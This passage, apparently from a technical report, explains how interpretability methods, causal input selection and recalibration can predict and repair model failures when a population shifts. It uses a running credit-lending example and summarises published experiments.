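To do this, researchers study a network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates between its input and its output. In the transformer networks behind modern language models, *attention* determines how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part, and each layer has several attention *heads* that do this separately. A *probe* is a simple model trained to recover specific information from the activations. A *causal intervention* changes some activations partway through a calculation to test whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo,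 Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists poor performance under distribution shift among the limitations of such methods, so the claim needs direct tests.

### Forecasting a rule from attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The source data contained correctly nested strings, such as "(())", and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could classify all of these correctly either by checking that the numbers were equal or by checking that the parentheses were correctly nested. The unfamiliar data were 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order. The counting rule accepts these strings, but the nesting rule rejects them.

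All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on the source data. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks accepted everything, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. That rule would have been right only 75% of the time on the source data, so these networks cannot have relied on it there, and nobody could have discovered it from their answers on that data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training.

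To predict the rule, the researchers looked at attention at the end of each source string, where the network classifies the string. In some networks, an attention head clearly separated the positions that broke the nesting rule from those that did not. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected most of the strings had no such head, so this sign would have missed them.

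Li and colleagues also compared the sign with two other forecasts. One used only the network's design settings, such as its number of layers. The other used statistics about attention that ignored nesting, such as how concentrated the attention was. The table gives each forecast's AUC for distinguishing networks that follow the nesting rule from those that do not.

| Basis of the forecast | Other networks with the same settings available | Settings not seen before |
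|---|---|---|
| Design settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When researchers already knew how similar networks behaved, a network's design settings predicted failure better than its internal signs did. The internal signs were useful for a new design, where the settings alone were little better than chance. A lender with one network and no record of how similar networks behaved is closer to the new-design case.

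In a second task, 79 transformers turned English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that has learned the grammar moves "does". The two rules gave the same results on all the source sentences. Li and colleagues looked for an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, and 59 of the networks had one. Of those 59, 76% mostly followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of all the networks that mostly followed it had such a head.

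These figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks followed the grammatical rule, so predicting that rule for every network would have been right 67% of the time. Using the head improves this only modestly, to 72%.

### A sign of a rule may not be part of it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns that predicted the nesting rule also helped the networks follow it. They replaced the patterns with uniform attention, so that each head gave equal weight to everything it could attend to. Networks with one type of predictive head then followed the rule less, which suggests that those patterns had helped. But networks with the more common type followed the rule more closely, so those patterns had been reducing the behavior they predicted. In the question task, removing the predictive heads' patterns made almost no difference.

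A pattern can therefore help to forecast a rule without being part of the mechanism that carries it out, just as a symptom can help a doctor recognise a disease that it does not cause. This matters when repairing a network, because removing the pattern may leave the problem in place or make it worse.

The same intervention lowered accuracy on the source strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often changed accuracy on the unfamiliar strings substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. If a developer disables part of a network and sees no change on source data, that part may still matter in the target population. One possible reason is that other parts of the network compensate only on familiar data.

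The test had favourable conditions because the researchers knew both candidate rules, could make data to tell them apart, and had hundreds of networks to compare. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that most studies of the circuits inside networks examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. Such a study cannot show whether an internal pattern reliably goes with a particular behaviour.

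### Forecasting which answers are right

Researchers can also try to predict whether a model's individual answers are correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on five tasks, mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They created ten unfamiliar settings by changing each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy, such as adding spelling mistakes or translating part of the question.

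In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Earlier research had identified the steps that a language model uses for this, including a comparison of the price with each bound. Huang and colleagues used that knowledge in a method called *counterfactual simulation*:

1. Give the model a new question and record the activations that represent a comparison.
2. Insert them into the model's calculation for an old question that it answered correctly.
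3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the inserted comparison implies.
4. Repeat this with several old questions. The more often the check succeeds, the more likely the model's answer to the new question is to be right.

A correct answer should depend on the comparison, not on incidental details such as the currency symbol. If the inserted comparison works only when certain details are present, the model has probably stopped using the method that worked before.

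Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence and with an ordinary probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for four of the ten settings, with the familiar version of each task first. For methods with several versions, it shows the best result in each setting.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
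|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The ordinary probe was the best method on the familiar price questions but lost most of its predictive power when the currency format changed. It had probably relied on activations that correlated with correct answers only in the original format. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUC was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods.

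The advantage was large when researchers understood how the model solved the task, and small for the multiple-choice exam. That exam covers subjects from law to algebra, so its questions share little beyond their format. A model that predicts default may also have no simple sequence of steps that researchers can identify.

Counterfactual simulation needs the new questions but not their answers, so a lender could use something like it only after applications arrived. The AUCs also come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They measure how well the method ranks answers by reliability, but not what share will be right in the new setting.

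Huang and colleagues changed only details that should not affect the answer. For example, a price of 8 is between 5 and 10 whether it is in dollars or lira. The experiments therefore exclude concept shift by design.

### Present in the network, but not used

As the ordinary probe's failure suggests, a probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it.

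Suppose a credit network calculates two internal values, m and a. The first is 1 for movers and 0 for everyone else, and the second is the applicant's age. The network then predicts

risk = 5% + 15% × m + 0 × a

A probe can recover age perfectly from a, but the network does not use age in its prediction. A reviewer could confirm this by replacing one applicant's value of a with another's, which would leave the risk unchanged. Replacing a mover's value of m with a non-mover's would lower the risk from 20% to 5%, which would show that the network uses the information about moving house that m contains.

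Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, studied this difference in networks that model physical systems. One such system is a swinging pendulum, whose total energy stays fixed if nothing slows it down. They trained a network to predict the pendulum's next position and speed, then used a probe to estimate the pendulum's energy from the network's activations. The probe's R² was 1.00, which means the activations accounted for essentially all the variation in energy.

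Next, the researchers replaced the energy information for one state of the pendulum with that from another, and correlated the change in the network's prediction with the difference in energy. The correlation was −0.01, so the network was not using the energy information that the probe had found. The prediction didn't require it, because the current position and speed already determine the next ones. When the researchers added an output that depended on energy, computed from the same activations, the correlation rose to 0.97.

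This distinction predicted success on unfamiliar data in a further experiment. Liao and Cao studied twelve models for a task that offered a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but six failed on unfamiliar data, with an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six had an accuracy of 1.00. A measure of how much each model used the quantity, based on the replacement test, was about −0.13 for the models that failed and 0.66 for those that succeeded. Across all twelve, it correlated with accuracy on the unfamiliar data at 0.97.

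A reviewer who relied on the probe would have approved all twelve models. The correlation of 0.97 is less precise than it sounds because the models formed two groups. If all six models in each group had given identical results, the correlation would have been exactly 1, even with only two distinct results to compare. The experiment shows that the measure can separate models that take a shortcut from models that do not, but it does not show that the measure can predict how much accuracy an ordinary model will lose. Liao and Cao describe the shortcut task only briefly and note that nobody has yet tested the measure on a large model's main task.

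A network may use information even when a test finds no sign that it does. Networks often store the same information in several places, so replacing one copy may have little effect. In Liao and Cao's pendulum networks with an energy-related output, the measured effect of replacement fell from 0.70 to 0.19 as the hidden layer grew from 16 to 64 units, although the probe worked equally well at every size. They attribute the fall to extra copies of the information, not to the larger networks using it less.

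These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who could forecast a network's rule from patterns that did not carry it out. In the parentheses task, the predictive pattern was informative because only some networks had it. Every model in the shortcut task contained the relevant quantity, so its presence could not distinguish among them. A researcher with many networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar data is known can learn which signs are informative. Someone with a single network can't make that comparison, and needs evidence that the network uses the information.

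### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

The case closest to a demographic shift is an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising either profession or gender. They then tested it on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, where a classifier that used only gender would be right half the time.

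To find what the classifier used, they needed to break its activations into parts that people could understand. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. It learns these features by minimising

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

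where the reconstruction error measures how much the rewritten activations differ from the originals, and a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as female pronouns or hospital work.

Marks and colleagues identified the features that affected the classifier's output, and a person judged from example texts which of them concerned gender rather than profession. Removing those features raised accuracy on the balanced biographies from just over 60% to just under 90%. Retraining the classifier on the original data with the features still removed raised accuracy to about 93%, roughly the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The correction did not require any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

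This goes further than forecasting failure, because the researchers found a misleading rule inside the network and removed it. But a person had to decide that gender should not matter and recognise the features that represented it. A feature for short credit histories would be harder to question, because relying on it looks sensible.

### Why sparse features may not carry over

Sparse features can depend on the data used to find them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers used text from chats to find a feature for refusing harmful requests. The feature failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text. If a lender labelled features using its source applicants, the labels might likewise be wrong for newcomers.

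Confounded data make the labels especially uncertain. Lee and colleagues imagine translation data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that is active for all of them could represent either "doctor" or "man", and a researcher can't tell which without cases that separate the two, such as a female doctor. A feature found only in biographies of female nurses would be just as ambiguous, as would a credit feature that is active for applicants with short files if all the applicants used to label it are young.

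A sparse autoencoder can also miss the concept a reviewer is looking for, as Cirillo and colleagues warn. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built three autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Each accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% that the features do not describe. Biderman and colleagues also note that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

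Even a correctly labelled feature may not affect the behaviour that matters. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, but cautioned that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying, and both differ from actually lying. They changed the model's output by manipulating such features, which is better evidence than a label alone, but acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully captured the model's calculations.

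### When interpretation can count as evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that understanding a network's internal workings could itself be a form of evaluation. Two networks with the same test score may rely on different mechanisms, one sound and the other fragile, and only examining the mechanisms can tell the networks apart before the fragile one fails. Interpretation could help developers repair known errors, detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and anticipate failures that no existing test covers.

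They also set conditions for trusting such an evaluation. An interpretation must be *falsifiable*, meaning some experiment could prove it wrong; *reproducible*, meaning repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including on somewhat different data; and *predictive*, meaning it can be used to forecast correctly what the network will do under new conditions. For example, a lender can test the claim "This network will raise the predicted risk of people who move, even if they keep their phone number" by running the network on such people, whereas "This network has learned about moving house" is too vague to test.

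Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. They give attention patterns the lowest rating on all three conditions. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that attention patterns deserve a higher rating for prediction, at least in small networks with known rules. Li and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues, who used attention patterns to propose a specific way a model would fail. This is the kind of advance prediction Lee and colleagues ask for, but it concerned one constructed illusion, not a change of population.

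### From a known rule to a new population

None of these experiments predicts how a model will perform on a new human population. They use strings of parentheses, physical systems or text, and the researchers knew the right answers with certainty. For example, "))((" is wrongly nested wherever it appears, and a female professor is still a professor. But researchers can't tell from a definition whether people who have moved house will repay a loan.

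A replacement test on the lender's network would give the same result in targets A and B, because identical applicants produce identical activations. An internal method can show which rule the network uses, but not whether that rule holds in the target population.

To find out whether its network uses a recorded move, the lender can change that input and run the network again. Internal methods are more useful for information that no input records directly. For example, a network might infer from new accounts, low limits and several applications that someone is a recent immigrant. The lender could train a probe on past borrowers whose date of arrival it knows, replace the information the probe finds with that of settled residents, and count how many decisions change. A large number would justify a closer look at those decisions, but a small number would be weaker evidence that immigrant status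 doesn't affect them, since the network might hold the same information elsewhere.

Knowing the rule can also help the lender decide whose outcomes to collect first. Suppose the lender finds that its network relies on changes of phone number, not on moves. In a new city where 60% of applicants moved and half of those kept their number, the two rules give different predictions for 30% of applicants. The source data contain nobody like them, so the lender has no evidence about how often they default. Lending to a random sample of this group would let it estimate their default rate and check whether the network is right to treat them like people who never moved.

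## Choosing inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable

A developer can limit which rules a model could learn by training it only on inputs whose relation to the outcome should be the same in both populations. The usual proposal is to keep inputs that cause the outcome and leave out those that merely correlate with it. Losing a job makes a loan harder to repay almost anywhere, but a change of phone number predicts default only where people in financial trouble tend to change their numbers.

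### Why causes should carry over

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents the reasoning. If a model's inputs include all the direct causes of an outcome, people with the same values of those causes should still have the same outcome rate when something other than how the causes produce the outcome changes, such as how common each cause is. P(Y | X) is then the same in the source and target populations, which differ only by covariate shift.

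This argument depends on several conditions. The inputs must include every direct cause, because a missing one, such as savings, can change the outcome rate among people with the same recorded inputs. No unrecorded variable may affect both the inputs and the outcome. The process that produces the outcome must also stay the same, and it would change if the new country's bankruptcy law made default less costly.

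Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that, if the conditions hold and the inputs may change by any amount, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the one that uses the causal weights. This guarantee is about the least favourable city a lender could enter, so a model with more inputs may still predict better in the city the lender actually enters.

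### Testing which inputs are stable

Developers often don't know which inputs are causes. *Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters and colleagues, looks for them in data from several environments, such as regions or years:

1. Divide the source data by environment. The developer does not need to know what differs between the environments.
2. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, test whether the outcome given that set has the same distribution in each environment. A quick version for linear models fits one regression to all the data and compares the average and spread of its errors across environments.
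3. Reject a set if the differences are too large to be chance, at a chosen significance level α.
4. Keep only the inputs that appear in every set that remains.

A hypothetical lender has two home regions and records job losses and house moves. In both regions, 20% of applicants who lost a job default and 5% of others do, whether or not they moved. In region 1, 20% of applicants lost a job, and 60% of them moved, compared with 10% of those who didn't lose a job. In region 2, 40% lost a job, and 20% of each group moved.

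| Set of inputs | Default rates, region 1 | Default rates, region 2 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | No |
| Moved house | 14% of movers, 6.5% of others | 11% of both | No |
| Lost job | 20% if lost, 5% if not | 20% if lost, 5% if not | Yes |
| Both | 20% if lost, 5% if not | 20% if lost, 5% if not | Yes |

Job loss is the only input in both stable sets, so the method keeps it and drops house moves. The true set of causes passes the test with a probability of at least 1 − α. When it passes, the method cannot keep an input outside that set, because it keeps only inputs that appear in every set that passes. With α at 5%, the method therefore includes a non-cause at most 5% of the time.

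The method achieves this by often identifying no causes. If job losses were equally common in both regions, the overall default rate would be equal too, so the empty set would pass and no input could appear in every passing set. The same happens whenever the data come from a single environment. The method can identify more causes when there are more environments and they differ more from each other.

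A lender that wants predictions should also be careful about using the final list as its inputs. The list may contain only some of the causes, and Peters and colleagues point out that an incomplete set may not give stable predictions. Choosing from the sets that passed the test is safer. Even those sets were tested only across the lender's home regions, and with little data an unstable set can pass because the test is too weak to reject it.

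Testing every set of inputs soon becomes impractical, since 20 inputs form more than a million sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning stable features instead of selecting inputs. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines the model as a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a predictor w, which predicts the outcome from them. Training minimises the total error over all environments, on the condition that w is the best possible predictor from those features in each environment separately.

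In the example, a representation that keeps only job loss meets this condition, because predicting 20% and 5% is best in both regions. A representation that keeps only moves fails it, because the best predictions are 14% and 6.5% in region 1 but 11% for everyone in region 2. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee that a predictor meeting the condition will remain stable in new environments covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

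### Marking where two populations differ

A developer who knows a good deal about the causes can use that knowledge directly. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study *transportability*, the question of when a causal effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. Their method starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst then marks each variable whose causes may affect it differently in the two populations, or whose unrecorded influences may differ. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that the same process produces it in both.

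The rules of causal inference then show whether the effect can be calculated and how. In the simplest case, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

The asterisk stands for the target population, and do(x) means that someone sets x, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The formula weights the source result for each group z by that group's share of the target.

Suppose a lender randomly assigns some borrowers in its home country to automatic payments. Among them, 6% of those under 30 and 2% of those 30 or older default. Under-30s make up 30% of borrowers at home and 70% in a new country. If age is the only relevant difference between the two countries' borrowers, the default rate with automatic payments should be 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2% = 3.2% at home and 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 2% = 4.8% in the new country.

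Now suppose the lender has no data on age and groups people by the length of their credit file. At home, everyone under 30 has a short file and nobody else does, so the two groups' default rates are again 6% and 2%. In the new country, 70% of borrowers have short files, and the formula gives 4.8% as before. But the two countries may have the same mix of ages, with many older people in the new country having short files only because the credit bureau is new. If age affects default and file length does not, the right answer is 3.2%, the home rate without reweighting.

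The lender's data would be identical in the two cases. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point using language skills as a proxy for age, and conclude that transportability depends on causes as well as statistics. In the diagram, the marker points to age in the first case and to file length in the second. Reweighting by age corrects a real difference, but reweighting by file length means treating older newcomers as young. There was a similar error with immigrants in the Federal Reserve's scorecards.

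A marker placed elsewhere requires a different calculation. If automatic payments changed z, for instance by changing people's bank balances, the weights would have to reflect that change. If the marker points directly at default, no reweighting by recorded inputs will work, and the lender needs outcomes from the new country. When the formula is applied to a prediction instead of an experiment, it becomes the importance weighting described earlier, and the diagram shows the assumption that weighting relies on.

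Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does, because the analyst must know where the populations differ as well as what the causes are. An analyst who knew nothing about the differences would have to mark every variable as possibly different, and then couldn't transfer any results from one population to the other.

### Sixteen tests on real data

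Nastl and Hardt tested whether models built on causes carry over better. They used 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and voting, 14 of which came from TableShift, a collection by Gardner and colleagues. Each task has a source and a target, such as different regions or racial groups. They classified the inputs for each task after consulting published research and a medical practitioner. The table shows how they classified the 25 inputs for predicting diabetes.

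| Class | Which inputs belong | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affect the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking | 4 |
| Arguably causal | Causal inputs, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome or where influence runs both ways | Obesity, diet, exercise | 17 |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects them | High blood pressure, heart disease | 6 |

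They then trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models given every available input were at least as accurate in the target as models given either selection of causal inputs, within the margin of error. They were also at least as accurate in the source. The causal models lost significantly more accuracy between source and target than the models with every input in seven tasks. They lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone.

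Comparing the full set of inputs with the narrow causal selection is a weak test, because models that used the narrow selection did little more than predict the more common outcome in seven of the 16 tasks, and for two intensive-care tasks it contained 5 of 7,491 inputs. The arguably causal selection gives a fairer comparison. It did better than the narrow one, but in 15 tasks its loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set, so leaving out the remaining inputs did not help. Ordinary models lose accuracy on all the TableShift tasks, so there should have been room for improvement.

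The result for anti-causal inputs was more surprising. In the five tasks that had them, models that used only those inputs did no better in the source than predicting the same outcome for everyone, and in two of the tasks the models did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the target in all five tasks.

The specialised methods did not help either. Eight tasks had enough data from several source populations to train invariant risk minimization and similar methods, but none of the methods improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction classified any input as a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person worked that year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

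Earlier work had given reasons for doubt. Nastl and Hardt credit *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) with identifying major failures of that method. They also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 comparison on image data, in which no method designed for new populations consistently beat ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues later found the same for tabular data.

Nastl and Hardt looked for better selections by drawing 500 random subsets of inputs for each task. Subsets significantly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. All the better subsets left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, and Nastl and Hardt could not explain why omitting it helped.

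### Why the extra inputs helped

Nastl and Hardt argue that data like these rarely meet the theory's conditions, not that the theory is wrong. They note that social scientists do not expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the causal labels may be wrong. They re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models did worst relative to other models. Many inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth and race for predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while the relation hardly changed for many of the other inputs. Either the labels were mistaken or unrecorded variables had distorted the relations.

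This may well explain the results, but it offers little help to a lender. Machlanski and colleagues could see which relations had changed because they had outcomes from both populations. A lender that does not yet have both sets of outcomes has to choose causes by judgment, as Nastl and Hardt did, and could easily make the same mistakes.

Reddy and colleagues blame unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. In their simulation where a model learned the wrong sign, invariant risk minimization and two other specialised methods made the same error. A model that also received summary statistics for each population, such as the average of the input, learned the right sign. Adding an input that carried information about the unrecorded variable improved the predictions further.

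The earlier savings example shows how such an input can help without being a cause. The default rate is 4% among applicants with savings and 20% among those without, and the share with savings falls from 75% in the source to 25% in the target. A model without data on savings predicts a default rate of 8% in both places, although the true rate in the target is 16%, so with a 10% cut-off it approves everyone. The model could also use data on who holds a premium bank card. The card has no effect on repayment, but 80% of people with savings hold one, compared with 10% of people without.

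| | Predicted risk, from source data | True risk in the target | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the card | 4.6% | 8.4% | 27.5% |
| No card | 13.6% | 18.9% | 72.5% |

With the card as an input, the average prediction in the target rises from 8% to 11.1%, closer to the true 16%, and the lender makes the right decision for each group, although the predictions are too low for both. The card's relation to default is not stable, so a developer who kept only inputs with stable relations would have removed it.

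The specialised methods also perform poorly because they have too few environments to learn from. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that researchers usually cannot tell from the available source populations which inputs are stable. Even when they can, those inputs may predict too weakly to be useful in a particular target population.

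### How much a relation must change before dropping it pays

The differences between source and target may also have been too mild for causal models to gain an advantage. A simplified version of a simulation by Machlanski and colleagues shows how large a change is necessary:

y = x + s · r + noise

Here x is a cause, r is another input whose relation to the outcome may change, and s is the strength of that relation. Let x, r and the noise be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the source s is 1, so a model with both inputs learns to predict x + r. Its average squared error in the target is 1 + (1 − s)², compared with 1 + s² for a model that uses only x.

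| Strength s in the target | Error with both inputs | Error with the cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no relation) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Dropping the unstable input improves predictions only if its relation to the outcome loses more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues simulated the first and last rows. The full model predicted better where nothing changed, and the causal model predicted better where the relation reversed. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal inputs did best only under a strong shift. The half-strength rule is exact only for this simple model. When inputs are correlated, the remaining ones provide some of the same information as the one that was dropped.

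### When to drop a predictive input

The case for dropping an input is strongest when there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the outcome to disappear or reverse, as with surgeons' ink marks on skin lesions or the fraud flag that one bank's staff add by hand. Reviewers can often identify such inputs before any outcomes arrive by asking why each input predicts the outcome. The developer should drop the input before training, then check whether the retrained model has replaced it with a close substitute. For example, removing house moves achieves little if the model can still use changes of phone number.

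A general suspicion that an input is unstable is a much weaker reason to drop it. Developers of hospital models often discard information about when staff ordered tests, because ordering habits differ between hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on intensive-care records. The researchers trained models to predict death using laboratory tests from the first 24 hours after admission. They trained the models on patients admitted on weekdays and applied them to patients admitted at weekends, when staff order tests differently. Ignoring the timing and choice of tests made predictions worse and made them carry over less well to weekend patients. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the difference between weekdays and weekends is milder than the difference between countries.

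If some outcomes from the target population are available, a developer can train models with and without a possibly unstable input on source data, then choose the one that predicts those outcomes better. Kostin and colleagues give an example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. Differences in skin tone change how one symptom appears, while the other may be equally informative in both populations. A developer could use the causes alone or add the second symptom, which would improve predictions if it is stable.

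For linear regression, they prove that the number of target outcomes needed to choose reliably is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in average squared error between the two versions in the target. Halving Δ doubles the number needed, or may quadruple it with simple cross-validation. With too few outcomes, no method can reliably find the better version, but large shifts tend to produce large differences, so a serious mistake is easier to detect.

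Account age is a harder case for a lender that serves recent immigrants, because it predicts repayment well in general but overstates newcomers' risk. The Federal Reserve's scorecard gives accounts about ten years old 1.49 points more than new ones. By the half-strength rule, a scorecard for newcomers should keep account age if the true difference between such accounts among newcomers is more than about 0.75 points. The lender could estimate that difference from the repayments of newcomers it has already lent to.

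## Finding the cause of a loss and repairing the model

Suppose the lender has outcomes from a new city, and its model makes more mistakes there than where it was trained. Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift need different repairs, and the wrong repair can make a sound model worse.

### Dividing the loss into three parts

Cai and colleagues, whose census experiments appeared earlier, developed a method for dividing such a loss. It compares the two populations on a *shared* mix of inputs, which gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both:

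T − S = (Cₛ − S) + (Cₜ − Cₛ) + (T − Cₜ)

S and T are the model's error rates in the source and target populations. Cₛ and Cₜ are the error rates it would have in those populations if both had the shared mix of inputs.

Suppose half the source applicants are employees and half are self-employed, and the model is wrong for 5% of the employees and 10% of the self-employed. In the target, half the applicants are self-employed and half are students, and the model is wrong for 20% of the self-employed and 30% of the students. Only the self-employed occur in both populations, so the shared mix consists entirely of them.

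| | People | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (S) | Employees and self-employed | 7.5% | |
| Shared mix, source outcomes (Cₛ) | Self-employed | 10% | +2.5 points |
| Shared mix, target outcomes (Cₜ) | Self-employed | 20% | +10 points |
| Target (T) | Self-employed and students | 25% | +5 points |

Of the 17.5-point loss, 2.5 points come from the absence of employees, who were easy to predict, in the target population. Another 10 come from concept shift, as the model makes more mistakes about self-employed people in the target population than in the training population. The last 5 come from students, who were not in the training data.

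Real populations usually overlap only partly, so the analyst finds the shared mix by training a classifier to tell source records from target records. If the samples are the same size and p is the classifier's probability that a record came from the target, a source record gets a weight of p and a target record gets 1 − p. No weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual records cannot dominate the result as they can in ordinary importance weighting. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions of the shared mix led to similar conclusions. They caution that the split between the two terms for a changed mix, here 2.5 and 5 points, can be somewhat arbitrary.

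The method needs outcomes from the target, but fewer than it takes to train a new model. If those outcomes cover only approved applicants, they can again hide the problem. In target B, the comparison would include only non-movers and show no concept shift.

A developer also cannot repair every loss. Suppose the lender measures error as the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. This error is 0.070 in the source. In target A, every predicted risk is correct, but the error rises to 0.115 because there are more movers, whose outcomes are harder to predict. In target B, the predicted risk for movers is four times the true risk, yet the error falls to 0.061 because there are fewer defaults. The lender should therefore check calibration within each group as well as dividing the change in error.

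### Correcting the odds

Under label shift, the model needs only one adjustment, which follows from a rule stated in *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on prediction models for tables. The new probability of each outcome is proportional to the old one times a weight that depends only on the outcome. For default and repayment, this means multiplying the odds of default by a constant:

new odds = old odds × [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

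πₛ and πₜ are the overall default rates in the source and the target. If a lender moves from a market with 3% default to one with 10%, the constant is (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.03 / 0.97) = 3.6. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 2%, the correction raises the odds from 0.020 to 0.073, which is a risk of 6.8%. Without the correction, a lender with a 10% cut-off would approve people whose true risk was as high as 29%.

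The same correction makes predictions less accurate under covariate shift. In target A, correcting the odds for the higher default rate would change the model's accurate predictions of 20% and 5% to 32% and 9%.

Outcomes can show which case applies. In the source, half of the defaulters had moved house, and under label shift that share would stay the same. In target A, 86% of defaulters had moved, which rules out label shift.

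A lender without outcome data might take πₜ from a credit bureau's published figures. It could also estimate πₜ from the applications by assuming label shift, but the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the data. In the lender's example, an error of one percentage point in the recorded share of movers changes the estimated default rate by about three points.

### Recalibrating from outcomes

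Once the lender has outcomes, it can estimate the calibration intercept a and slope b, then replace each prediction's log odds, L, with a + bL. Fitting only a, with b held at 1, multiplies everyone's odds by the same constant, as the odds correction does. Fitting b as well also moves high and low predictions closer together if b is below 1. For example, if a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a predicted risk of 2% becomes 5.5% and one of 40% becomes 32%.

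This repair needs relatively few outcomes because it estimates only one or two numbers. With 400 borrowers and 40 defaults, the 95% interval for the constant that multiplies the odds runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.4 times the estimate.

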